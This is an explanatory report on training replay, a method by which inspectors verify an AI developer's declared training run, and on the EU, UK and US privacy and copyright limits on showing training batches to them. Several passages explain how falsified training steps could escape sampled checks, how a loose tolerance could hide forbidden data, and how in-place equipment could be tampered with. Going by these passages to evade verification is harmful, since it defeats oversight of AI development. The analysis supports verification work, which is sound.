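# Privacy, copyright and licensing limits on giving inspectors AI training data

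## What replay needs and what the training data contains

Training replay is a method of checking a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model and records the data it used. An inspector, such as a regulator, a treaty body or a team from another state, later picks a short stretch of the training, reruns it from one of the saved copies, and compares the result with the one the developer declared. The comparison is valid only if the rerun uses the same data as the original. That data may include people's personal details, copyrighted books and photographs, archives the developer holds under licence, and files uploaded by customers. Even a developer that is willing to be inspected may therefore lack the right to show the data to anyone else.

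*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replay for private disputes, as a way to show who had trained a stolen model and to let a model's owner check work done on other people's computers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to public rules, for a government overseeing the companies inside its borders or states overseeing one another under an agreement. The rules might cap the computing power that goes into a single model, require approval before a large run begins, or forbid training on certain material, such as code that exploits security holes. An outside observer cannot easily tell a permitted run from a forbidden one, because both use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

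Inspectors cannot rely only on testing the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a developer can hide a model's capabilities, and can lie about the training data if nobody checks. The problem is more serious between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments may refuse to restrain their own AI work when they cannot trust rivals to do the same. It considers only verification methods with some chance of keeping each side's models, data and code confidential.

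### How a replay works

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers, its weights, often billions of them. The developer breaks the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in batches. For each batch the training program works out the gradient, which shows how to nudge every weight so that the model would have predicted that batch slightly better. In its simplest form, one step of training looks like this:

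$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla L(W_t, B_t)$$

Here $W_t$ stands for the weights before the step, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the prediction error on that batch and $\eta$ for the step size. The new weights depend on the old weights, the batch and a few settings. Anyone who has all of these can repeat the step and should get nearly the same new weights.

During the original run, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and logs which examples went into each batch and in what order. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what each checkpoint has to hold besides the weights: the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place reached in the data. Leaving out any of these can make the rerun diverge from the original.

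The developer also has to commit to its batches and checkpoints before it learns what the inspector will check. It does this by handing over hashes of them, which is called a hashed commitment. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes, and nobody can compute the data directly from it. If the developer later produces different data, the hashes will not match.

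The inspector then issues a challenge. It picks one or more segments, a segment being the run of steps between two checkpoints, and does so at random so that the developer cannot prepare only the parts it expects to show. The developer produces the starting checkpoint and the batches, the inspector compares them with the hashes, and the training steps run again. Choi and colleagues give a test for the result:

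$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W} - W_{\text{end}} \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W} - W_{\text{start}} \rVert + \lVert W_{\text{end}} - W_{\text{start}} \rVert\right)} < \varepsilon$$

$W_{\text{start}}$ and $W_{\text{end}}$ are the weights in the two declared checkpoints, and $\hat{W}$ is the weights produced by the replay. The fraction measures how far $\hat{W}$ is from $W_{\text{end}}$, relative to how much the weights changed over the segment. It has to stay below a small tolerance, $\varepsilon$.

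The tolerance is there because ordinary chips add up long sums in varying order, so they round slightly differently each time, and these errors compound. Jia and colleagues measured them on a small image classifier, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run, with the same starting weights and batch order, gave about 0.96. A full rerun on such hardware would therefore prove little. It would also take too much computing power. Choi and colleagues note that a government that reran everything would use as much on audits as all the developers combined.

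Recent work has removed the noise, but it makes training slower. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.6 billion weights with every calculation in a fixed order, so any step replays bit for bit even on quite different hardware. Training ran about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. Xia and colleagues exactly replayed 2,100 steps from fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model) on models of 7 to 14 billion weights. Their method added only 13 to 50 per cent to the running time on a 7-billion-weight model, but the inspector needs the same type of chip and the same software as the developer.

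Sampling can miss falsified steps whichever method the inspector uses. If a run has 200 steps and the inspector checks ten of them, Xia and colleagues calculate a 5 per cent chance of catching a single falsified step, and a 41 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. Checking more segments improves the odds but exposes more data. Jia and colleagues calculate that an inspector who reruns a fraction $f$ of the steps in each of $E$ passes through a dataset can expect to see a share $1-(1-f)^E$ of it. Rerunning 1 per cent of the steps would expose 1 per cent of the data in a run with one pass, but about 87 per cent in a run with 200 passes, the number in their image experiments.

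### Why the data has to be exact

Replay does not allow a developer to black out private details first, as organisations often do when they must disclose documents. Suppose a training document contains a patient's name, and the developer replaces it with another name before showing the document to the inspector. This changes the model's prediction error on the name and on the words that follow, because the model predicts each word from the ones before it. The gradient for the batch therefore changes, the next step starts from different weights, and the difference carries forward to the end of the segment.

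Deleting the name can disrupt replay more than replacing it. Donaghy and colleagues join their documents end to end and feed the model fixed-length windows cut from that stream. Removing three tokens from one document moves every later token up three places, so all the following windows start and end at different points in the text. They require a replay to process exactly the same tokens in exactly the same order. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme in which scientists check one another's training runs, also depends on using the same data. Its replays reproduce an honest segment up to rounding noise, but not a segment computed on data other than the agreed data.

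One altered name among millions of tokens might not push the result past the tolerance. Choi and colleagues concede that any practical check is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples. But a developer that redacts to satisfy privacy law has to remove every name, address and account number from every document. A tolerance loose enough to allow all those changes would also give the developer room to hide forbidden data, and bit-for-bit replay allows no tolerance at all. With or without a tolerance, a redacted batch no longer matches the hash that the developer handed over, so it fails before the replay begins.

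A summary of the data is no use for replay, since it contains none of the tokens that the model trained on. A list of web addresses is not enough either, because some of the material may no longer be available when the inspector tries to fetch it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that its curators distribute as a table of links. Every link worked when the curators built the collection in early 2023, but 21.4 per cent of a random sample failed in April 2025. About a third of the failures were dead links, and in about a fifth the website refused access. An inspector who rebuilt the batches from those links would be missing about a fifth of the images. The developer therefore has to keep its own copies of the data for the replay to run on.

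If the developer redacts names before training begins, the redacted text is the training data, so a replay does not need the original text.

Suppose a batch holds 4 million tokens in 4,000 documents and a segment lasts 100 steps. Replaying one segment then uses 400,000 documents and 400 million tokens. These figures are invented, but they are close to real ones. The model of Donaghy and colleagues took in 4.7 million tokens per step for most of its run, its documents averaged 1,356 tokens, and its developers published a checkpoint every 100 steps, so there were roughly 348,000 documents between one checkpoint and the next. An inspector interested in only one step still has to start from the checkpoint before it and replay every step in between. The developer's lawyers can't realistically clear this much material by hand, since at one minute per document, 400,000 documents would take one reader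 more than three working years.

### What is in the data

Those documents can contain several kinds of protected material. Personal data, as defined by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Copyrighted works are works such as texts, pictures and code that others may not freely copy. Licensed collections are materials that the developer obtained under a contract, such as a newspaper's archive. Customer content is the prompts, files, conversations and fine-tuning data that users or businesses gave the developer under its terms of service. These categories can overlap. For example, a press photograph with a caption that names a private person is both personal data and a copyrighted work, and the developer may also have obtained it under a licence.

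The firmest figures are for personal data. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of CommonPool, or 12.8 million items, used software to flag possible private details and then checked flagged items by eye. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, including some documents that belonged to children. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

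They estimated the number of résumés from a sample. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After they discarded those that were illegible or obviously fake, 805 remained. For 168 of these, they found an online profile or news item that matched the résumé in at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. Scaling up from the 168 gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such résumés in the full collection. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some résumés and not everyone who writes one has a public profile. Of the 168, 112 gave a physical address, and some disclosed a disability, a religion, a criminal record or the birth dates of the writer's children.

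CommonPool's curators tried to clean it by running a face detector over the images so that the download script would blur faces by default. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed at least 100 million images of real human faces. Software that looks for private details in text also produces false positives. The tool Hong and colleagues used flagged names in 1.3 million captions in the sample, and when they checked its detections, many were wrong. Cleaning before training therefore reduces the personal data in a replay but does not remove all of it.

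At the rates in that sample, 400,000 items would include about five résumés traceable to a particular person and at least 3,000 unblurred faces. CommonPool consists of captioned pictures, so the figures for a text model would differ, but a segment of that size drawn from the open web would very likely still contain some personal data.

Copyrighted material is harder to count, because nothing in a page or a picture reliably shows who owns it. A dataset's licence may not cover its contents. CommonPool carries a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use, but Hong and colleagues observe that the licence covers the table of links and not the images, whose copyright usually belongs to the people who made them. Donaghy and colleagues assembled their training text from four public sources that they describe as permissively licensed. About 80 per cent of the text comes from web pages, and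 the only licence filter they added themselves applied to computer code, so the permissive label on the collections does not show who holds rights in the individual pages.

Outsiders have had little chance to measure licensed collections and customer content, because this material sits in private datasets and companies often do not disclose what they train on. In the fine-tuning setting that Xia and colleagues study, a client supplies a dataset and pays a provider to adapt a model to it, and the auditor is the client or someone the client appoints. This audit reveals no secrets, because the data goes back to its owner. A regulator inspecting the same provider would be an outsider to the client and would see a large part of the client's data, since fine-tuning sets are small. Xia and colleagues' main experiments used 32 examples per step from a public set of about 15,000, so a replay of 100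 steps would cover about a fifth of the set.

### Where the replay can run

What the inspector sees depends a good deal on whose machines run the replay. In the simplest arrangement, the inspector receives its own copy of the data and runs the replay itself. Choi and colleagues assume this arrangement and an inspector who can be trusted to keep the data secure, and they leave confidentiality to future work. Xia and colleagues also let their auditor inspect the checkpoints and batches it needs. The inspector doesn't have to trust anyone else's equipment, but the developer loses control of the copy.

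Shavit proposed a neutral cluster instead, an isolated set of computers that both sides trust. The developer first reports only hashes and later brings the real data into the cluster, where the replay runs and the inspector's programs can check whether the data complies with the rules. The inspector learns the outcome without seeing the raw text. But the data leaves the developer's premises, and the cluster has to satisfy two parties who may be adversaries. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list small clusters of this kind among the things that still need to be built.

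In-place replay takes place on equipment inside the developer's facility. The data stays there, and only an agreed result leaves, which might be just a pass or a fail. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar commercial arrangement, in which the provider of a proprietary model gives its client hashes of the intermediate results of training and the client chooses which layers and steps to verify. Xia and colleagues note that the scheme depends on trust in a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware that is meant to resist tampering by the machine's owner. An inspector who accepts in-place replay must similarly trust equipment housed by the developer it is checking.

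## What data protection law says about showing personal data to an inspector

The GDPR applies to a replay wherever the replay runs. Under the regulation, "processing" includes storing a record, reading it, sending it to someone else and feeding it to a training program. A developer that reruns a segment on its own machines therefore processes the personal data in it, and so does an inspector that takes a copy away.

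An outside inspector might ask a developer in Dublin for the batches behind one segment of a language model's training, some 400,000 documents taken from web pages, so that it can rerun the segment on its own computers. No court has ruled on a request like this. The text of the GDPR answers some of the legal questions, such as which grounds for using data are open to a public body and which of them need a statute. Courts decide case by case whether a given inspection is necessary or proportionate. The closest rulings concern a failed bank's shareholders, a German register of foreign residents and the members of a Dutch tennis association, so a lawyer would have to argue much of the case by analogy.

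### Whether the batch is personal data for the inspector

Data is personal if it is about an identifiable person. Under Recital 26 in the regulation's preamble, a court deciding whether someone is identifiable must consider all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. For years lawyers disagreed about whether a record is personal data for both sender and recipient, or only for the sender, when only the sender can tell whom it is about.

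The Court of Justice of the EU took up that question in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with each writer's name replaced by a code that only the SRB could match to the name. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told the writers about Deloitte. A lower court annulled that finding in 2023, and the Court of Justice set the annulment aside on 4 September 2025.

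The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, but that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for the recipient, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). However, Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the Court takes the sender's viewpoint at the time of collection when it judges the duty to tell people who will receive their data. The SRB therefore had to tell the writers that Deloitte would receive their data, even if Deloitte could identify none of them. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR contains identical definitions.

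This ruling does not help a developer that hands over raw web text, because a résumé with a name and an address identifies its owner to whoever reads it. Storing the text as token numbers, as training programs do, does not change this. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in a formal opinion on AI that information can relate to a person even in a format that only machines read, because software can easily extract it (*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, 2024).

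The ruling could help a developer that replaced names with codes before training and kept the key, since a replay would then run on the coded text. The inspector may still be able to identify someone from the rest of the text, for example by searching for a distinctive sentence from a public web page and finding the page and the name. In Breyer (2016), the Court of Justice treated identification as unlikely where the law prohibits it, so a legal ban on identifying people would strengthen the developer's case, but it could not make a batch anonymous if the names were still in it.

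The inspector also needs checkpoints, which may themselves be personal data. The EDPB warns that personal details can stay "absorbed" in a model's weights, where others may be able to extract them. It regards a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of getting data about any person out of it, whether by attacking the weights or by asking it questions. Filters on a chatbot's answers reduce the risk from questions but do little to prevent extraction by an inspector who holds the weights.

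With in-place replay, an inspector who learns only that a segment passed or failed receives no personal data. The developer still has its own duties, including stating in its privacy notices the recipients of the data, or at least the categories of recipient. Article 4(9) exempts public authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry under EU or national law, but it would not cover private auditors or most treaty bodies. A developer that expects such inspectors should therefore mention them in its notice from the start.

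### Who is responsible for the replay

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data for a controller and follows its instructions. The developer is the controller for training on web pages. An inspector that chooses the segments and acts on the result has its own purpose, so it also becomes a controller and must secure the data and answer people who ask about it.

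The developer could instead hire an auditor as its processor. Article 28 would then require a contract binding the auditor to the developer's instructions, which is awkward for an independent check. An auditor that departed from those instructions to pursue its own aims would count as a controller.

An inspector may be responsible for the processing of personal data even if it never sees the data. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching from door to door, the Court of Justice held that a party can be jointly responsible for processing without having access to the data. By that reasoning, an inspector that picks a segment and orders it to be rerun inside the developer's building could be a joint controller. The EDPB advises parties to settle their roles before processing starts.

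A developer that holds a business customer's files as that customer's processor may disclose them only on the customer's instructions or when EU or national law requires it.

### The legal basis

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1). The developer needs a basis for disclosing the batch and the inspector needs one for using it, but the two can differ. Consent is impractical because nobody can contact everyone who appears in 400,000 web pages. The realistic options are a legal obligation (point c), a task in the public interest or under official authority (point e), and legitimate interests (point f).

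The developer could rely on a legal obligation as its basis for sharing the data, and a government inspector could rely on a public task. Article 6(3) allows either basis only under EU law or the law of a member state that binds the party concerned. That law must pursue a public interest and be proportionate to its aim, and it may specify the types of data, the permitted recipients and the storage period. A party relying on either basis does not have to weigh its own interests against those of the people in the data, because the legislature is supposed to have done so already, in terms clear enough for people to foresee the result. Without Article 6(3), a company could avoid this weighing by signing a contract that obliged it to disclose. A voluntary safety commitment, an audit agreement or a US statute does not count as a legal obligation here, even if it is binding in other ways.

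Without a suitable EU or national law, the Dublin developer has to rely on legitimate interests. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, but a private auditor can. Under the EDPB's test, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. Showing a sceptical outsider how a model was trained would probably qualify as such an interest, since the EDPB accepts examples as ordinary as developing a chatbot to assist users.

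It is harder to predict how authorities will weigh the interests involved. The EDPB tells them to consider how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns and what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who posted a résumé online in 2015 probably did not expect an AI company to train on it, let alone pass it to an auditor. But the auditor has no interest in the person, makes no decision about them and can delete the batch once the replay is over.

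If a developer relies on legitimate interests, people also have a right to object under Article 21. A person who objects on grounds relating to their own situation can stop the processing unless the developer shows compelling reasons to continue. Each successful objection removes a record from a batch that has to be complete. The right also applies to processing based on a public task, but not to processing based on a legal obligation, so developers have a further reason to prefer a statutory obligation.

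### Whether inspection is a compatible purpose

Article 5(1)(b) requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. A developer that collected web pages to train a model could argue that checking the training is part of the same project, and the EDPB accepts that different stages of developing a model may belong to a single processing activity. The argument is weaker when the inspector is enforcing a treaty, because that aim is unrelated to building the model.

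Article 6(4) allows a change of purpose if a law authorises it as a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public objectives, including national security and "a monitoring, inspection or regulatory function" connected with official authority. Where no such law exists, the developer must assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one by considering the link between them, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards in place.

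For a replay, some of these factors favor compatibility and others weigh against it. The purposes are closely linked, since the inspector is examining how the developer used the same data for its original purpose, and a verdict on the company has little effect on the people whose data is in the batch. But most of them never dealt with the developer, some of the data may concern their health, and a second copy held by someone else can leak. In-place replay removes the second copy but doesn't change the other facts. The EDPB left compatibility outside the scope of its opinion, so developers have little official guidance on how to weigh these factors for AI.

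Using personal data for scientific research is easier to justify, because Article 5(1)(b) already treats it as compatible with the original purpose. In a paper on pending reforms, the presidency of the Council of the EU ties "scientific research" to work that is independent, methodical and verifiable and that develops scientific knowledge. The mutual checks between scientists in *SciCheck* might qualify, but an inspection to enforce a rule probably would not.

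### How much data the inspector may see

Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits personal data to what the purpose requires. Random sampling of whole batches seems hard to reconcile with this principle, because the inspector receives every document in the segments it picks, and most of them are irrelevant to the rule it is enforcing. If the rule only caps computing power, the content of all the documents is irrelevant.

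But replay depends on both the random choice and the complete batch. What the inspector needs therefore depends heavily on how it states its purpose. Confirming that a declared batch produced the declared weights requires running the whole batch through the training program, but the inspector does not necessarily have to read it. To find out whether the developer trained on forbidden material, it might be enough to run a scanning program inside the developer's building and report any matches.

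The principle also leaves open how confident the inspector may seek to be of detecting cheating. In Xia and colleagues' example, ten steps of a 200-step run are falsified. Checking ten steps gives a 41 per cent chance of detection, and raising that to 95 per cent means checking 51. The inspector would then process about a quarter of the run instead of a twentieth, and would have to justify the extra processing by what is at stake. A developer could reply that a 41 per cent risk of discovery at every inspection already deters cheating.

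Recital 31 sets a rough outer limit on disclosure requests from public authorities, which should be in writing, reasoned and occasional, and should not concern the whole of a filing system. A request for a few segments of the training set fits that description much better than an order to deliver all of it.

### Health, religion and other sensitive details

Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and several other sensitive matters unless one of ten exceptions applies. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023), the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. The EDPB tells authorities to take this ruling into account for AI models.

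Replay is uncomfortably close to the facts of that ruling, because the inspector needs the batch undivided. If only one document in 100,000 revealed someone's illness or faith, a segment of 400,000 documents would have a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one. The captioned photograph of a child in hospital that Hong and colleagues found would be enough on its own to bring a batch within the ruling.

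One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It requires a clear affirmative act by the person concerned, and the EDPB says that public availability alone is not enough. A caption that somebody else wrote about a child therefore cannot qualify. The exception for substantial public interest is more promising, but it needs a basis in EU or national law, with specific safeguards. Criminal records, which some of the résumés in Hong and colleagues' sample disclosed, fall under Article 10. They may be processed only under the control of an official authority or when a law authorises it.

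A developer could respond by citing GC and Others (2019), in which the Court of Justice applied the prohibition to a search engine only within the limits of the operator's responsibilities, powers and capabilities. A stricter reading would have made search engines nearly impossible to run, and developers can argue the same about training on the web. The analogy is weaker for an inspection, because the inspector asks for a particular batch and can choose a method that reveals less.

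### Keeping the batches until the inspection

The storage limitation rule in Article 5(1)(e) bars a controller from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purposes require. Once training ends, the developer may no longer need the exact batches. But replay requires the developer to keep them unchanged until the inspector arrives, perhaps years later.

Inspection can be a purpose for keeping data if the developer has a legal basis for it. A developer subject to an existing inspection scheme can cite that scheme. One that stores everything in case a future treaty requires it would have trouble meeting the EDPB's condition that a legitimate interest must be "real and present, not speculative".

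Individuals can force deletion sooner. Article 17 gives them a right to erasure if, for example, the developer no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully, or if they have successfully objected to the processing. The developer must normally respond within one month, or within three if requests are complex or numerous, so it will often have to decide on a request long before any inspection. Deleting even one record means its batch no longer matches the hash. Whether the developer can lawfully keep a complete archive therefore depends on the exceptions in Article 17(3).

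| Exception in Article 17(3) | What it requires | Could it protect stored batches? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression and information | Processing necessary to exercise that freedom | Hardly, since an inspection publishes nothing |
| Legal obligation or public task | For an obligation, EU or national law that requires the processing | Yes, if a law orders developers to keep them |
| Public health | A public interest in that field | Only in unusual cases |
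| Archiving, research or statistics | Erasure would defeat or seriously impair the aim | Perhaps for checks between scientists |
| Legal claims | Data necessary to establish, exercise or defend a claim | Perhaps, once a dispute exists or is in clear prospect |

A developer might invoke the exception for legal claims by arguing that its archive is evidence against a future accusation. Article 17 does not specify how close the claim has to be, but a court would probably require something more concrete than an imaginable lawsuit, because otherwise companies could refuse almost every erasure request. Article 18 provides for "restriction", under which a controller keeps data but largely stops using it. The person concerned has the right to demand restriction, but a developer cannot impose it on someone who is entitled to erasure.

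Data protection authorities can also order deletion themselves. According to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, if a developer trained a model unlawfully, they may require it to erase some or all of the dataset or to retrain the model. Erasure would destroy the evidence needed for a replay, so two authorities dealing with the same developer would have to agree on which acts first.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

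On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* (Millendorf) explains that one amendment would add three sentences to the definition of personal data. Data would not count as personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The change would have helped inspectors who receive batches of coded data, but not those who receive names.

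Member states opposed the new definition. A draft dated 20 February 2026 dropped it, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. That position keeps the existing definition and adds a provision on standards for pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026).

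The Commission proposed a new Article 88c to confirm that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. A Council draft rejected it in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but by October the governments had restored it as Article 88bis. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), reads the text as making almost any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reads it more narrowly, with Article 6 remaining the legal basis and people keeping their right to object. On noyb's reading, a developer could probably rely on the new article to show a batch of data to a private auditor. A public inspector could not rely on it, because it would still be unable to use legitimate interests as a legal basis.

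The proposed rules on sensitive data could make replay harder. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. The Commission's version required developers to remove such data when they found it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, to keep it from third parties. A stricter May 2026 draft required them to protect data they could not erase "against any further processing", according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. A replay is further processing on any ordinary reading, so wording like this could bar a developer from replaying a batch that contains a stray medical detail, even if the original training on it was lawful.

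None of these changes is law yet. White notes that the EU institutions can't start negotiating a final text until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. In December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused over a split inside the largest political group.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

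The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so most of this analysis applies there too. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then loosened several rules that matter for inspections. It lists "recognised legitimate interests" that a company can pursue without weighing them against the interests of the people concerned. One of these is disclosing data to a body that requests it for a public task with a basis in law, and the Act treats such a disclosure as compatible with the purpose the data was collected for. The Act also lets ministers list treaties that can serve directly as a basis for processing, beginning with an agreement with the United States on electronic evidence of serious crime. The UK could therefore implement an inspection treaty more easily than the EU, although the rules on minimisation and sensitive data would still apply.

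The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and the state laws restrict inspections less. California's Consumer Privacy Act does not cover information if a business reasonably believes that the person or widely distributed media lawfully made it public, which excludes much of the web. The Act's right to deletion applies only to information that the business collected from the person, so it mostly does not cover scraped pages. The Act also lets companies comply with the law and with inquiries by federal, state or local authorities, but that wording does not cover a private auditor or a foreign inspector. Virginia's law has similar exemptions, but it generally requires consent before a company processes sensitive data.

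### Whether a statute or treaty would be enough

An EU regulation on training inspections could remove most of the obstacles for the Dublin developer. It could require developers to keep their batches for two years, and it could give a named inspectorate access to a fixed share of each run, chosen at random. It could also forbid the inspectorate to identify anyone and require it to delete its copies afterwards. The developer's lawful basis for processing the data would then be a legal obligation, and the inspectorate's would be a public task. The same law could authorise the new purpose, provide the safeguards that Article 9 requires for sensitive data and protect the archive from erasure requests.

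A treaty could do the same if the EU joined it, because the EU's agreements bind its member states and form part of EU law. A treaty that only Ireland joined would count once Irish law gave effect to it. An agreement between the United States and China would give the developer no basis. Governments might argue that such inspections concern national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states, but a developer could not safely assume that this made it exempt from EU law. In Privacy International (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when a government ordered telecoms companies to pass data to its security agencies.

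Statutes and treaties must also respect the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the Court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data about everyone's communications, partly because it covered people with no link to any crime. In 2017 it blocked a planned agreement with Canada on airline passenger data until the parties changed the text. A law requiring developers to preserve training data would be easier to defend, because they already hold the data and the purpose would be to check on them. But it would still cover a huge number of people who had done nothing to attract attention.

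The most serious difficulty is necessity. The EDPB asks whether the processing will achieve its purpose and whether a less intrusive way exists. If the inspector can reach the same verdict through in-place replay, giving them a copy is unnecessary, and a statute that required it would be open to challenge. The outcome then depends largely on how good the alternative has to be. The EDPB looks for one that works "just as effectively". In Huber (2008), on Germany's central register of foreign residents, the Court's adviser Miguel Poiares Maduro set a lower standard, requiring the alternative only "to perform adequately". The Court would accept the central register if it allowed authorities to apply the residence rules more effectively. Under the Court's approach, an inspector could insist on a copy for as long as replay in the developer's building missed frauds that a replay elsewhere would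 catch.

In-place replay is the strongest alternative to a handover. Another is to ask people first. The Court suggested in a 2024 ruling that the Dutch tennis association could have done this before it sold its members' details to sponsors, but a developer cannot ask the people whose data is in scraped web pages. The EDPB accepts that the available alternatives depend on whether the company has a direct relationship with the people concerned. A third option is to review documents, which is less intrusive and is how the EDPB expects authorities to begin when a developer claims that its model is anonymous. But these documents contain the developer's own account, which a replay is meant to check. Whether in-place replay is as effective as a handover depends on whether a developer could tamper with the equipment and fake the result. An inspector that wants its own copy of the data would have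 to show that this risk is real.

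## What copyright law says about copying works for an inspection

Copyright law restricts copying even if nobody looks at the copies. In-place replay can keep personal details from an inspector, but it still copies the works in the batch by running them through the developer's computers again. The developer and the inspector therefore need either the rightsholders' permission or an exception, which is a rule that lets someone use a work without permission. They can't get permission from the owners of 400,000 web documents, so they have to find an exception. No court has yet applied one to a training inspection.

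### The copies a replay makes

The developer first has to keep the works after training ends. Keeping a file makes no new copy, but some copyright exceptions protect a copy only while a particular purpose lasts. Each backup makes a new copy, as does sending the data to the inspector's office or to a neutral cluster. The replay then loads each batch into the memory of the machines that run it. Verfassungsblog (2025) lists similar acts in ordinary training: copying works into a dataset, formatting them and processing them.

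Reading a work does not infringe copyright. Opening a document on a screen creates a temporary copy, but in Public Relations Consultants Association (2014) the Court of Justice of the EU held that people who view a web page need no permission for that copy. Showing works to a few officials is also unlikely to count as communicating them to the public, which is a separate right. In BY v CX (2020), one party to a lawsuit had emailed a court a page from the other's website, including a photograph, as evidence. The Court of Justice held that this was not communication to the public, because the recipients were a closed group of people performing public functions. The main legal risk therefore comes from the copies made before anyone reads the works.

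### Text and data mining in the EU

The EU's 2019 copyright directive (2019/790) has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. Article 4 covers everyone else, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Hacker (2026) explains in *AI in EU Law* that commercial AI developers can generally rely only on Article 4.

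The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether Article 4 covers AI training. The first generative AI case to reach it is Like Company v Google, in which a Hungarian publisher accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. The Court's adviser, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, treats training as an act of copying that needs an exception. According to a press release of 3 November 2026 from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks the mining exception generally permits it. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that developers still may not take works from plainly illegal sources such as pirate libraries or get round technical locks, and that they must respect opt-outs, for example in a website's robots.txt file.

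Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate. They may not answer the training question at all, because he advised them to reject it as hypothetical. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, copyright scholars Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) also urged the Court to be cautious.

If training is text and data mining, a replay probably is too, since it performs the same calculation on the same text. The definition covers any automated analysis that generates information, and a replay generates the weights that this text produces. That is a reply to a rightsholder who objects that the inspector wants to learn about the developer and not about the works. In Kneschke v LAION (2024), the Hamburg Regional Court accepted that downloading pictures so that software could compare them with their captions was text and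 data mining. An appeal court upheld the outcome in December 2025.

Keeping the works until an inspector arrives is harder to justify. Article 4(2) lets a company keep its copies for as long as is necessary for text and data mining, and Germany's version of the rule requires deletion after that. Article 3(2), by contrast, lets research organisations keep copies for scientific research, "including for the verification of research results". A rightsholder would argue that the legislature considered verification and allowed it only for research. A developer could reply that checking a result is the last stage of producing it. It could also say that it still needs the corpus to train its next model, so the only extra thing it keeps for the inspector is a log of which documents went into which batch. This second argument fails once the developer retires the dataset.

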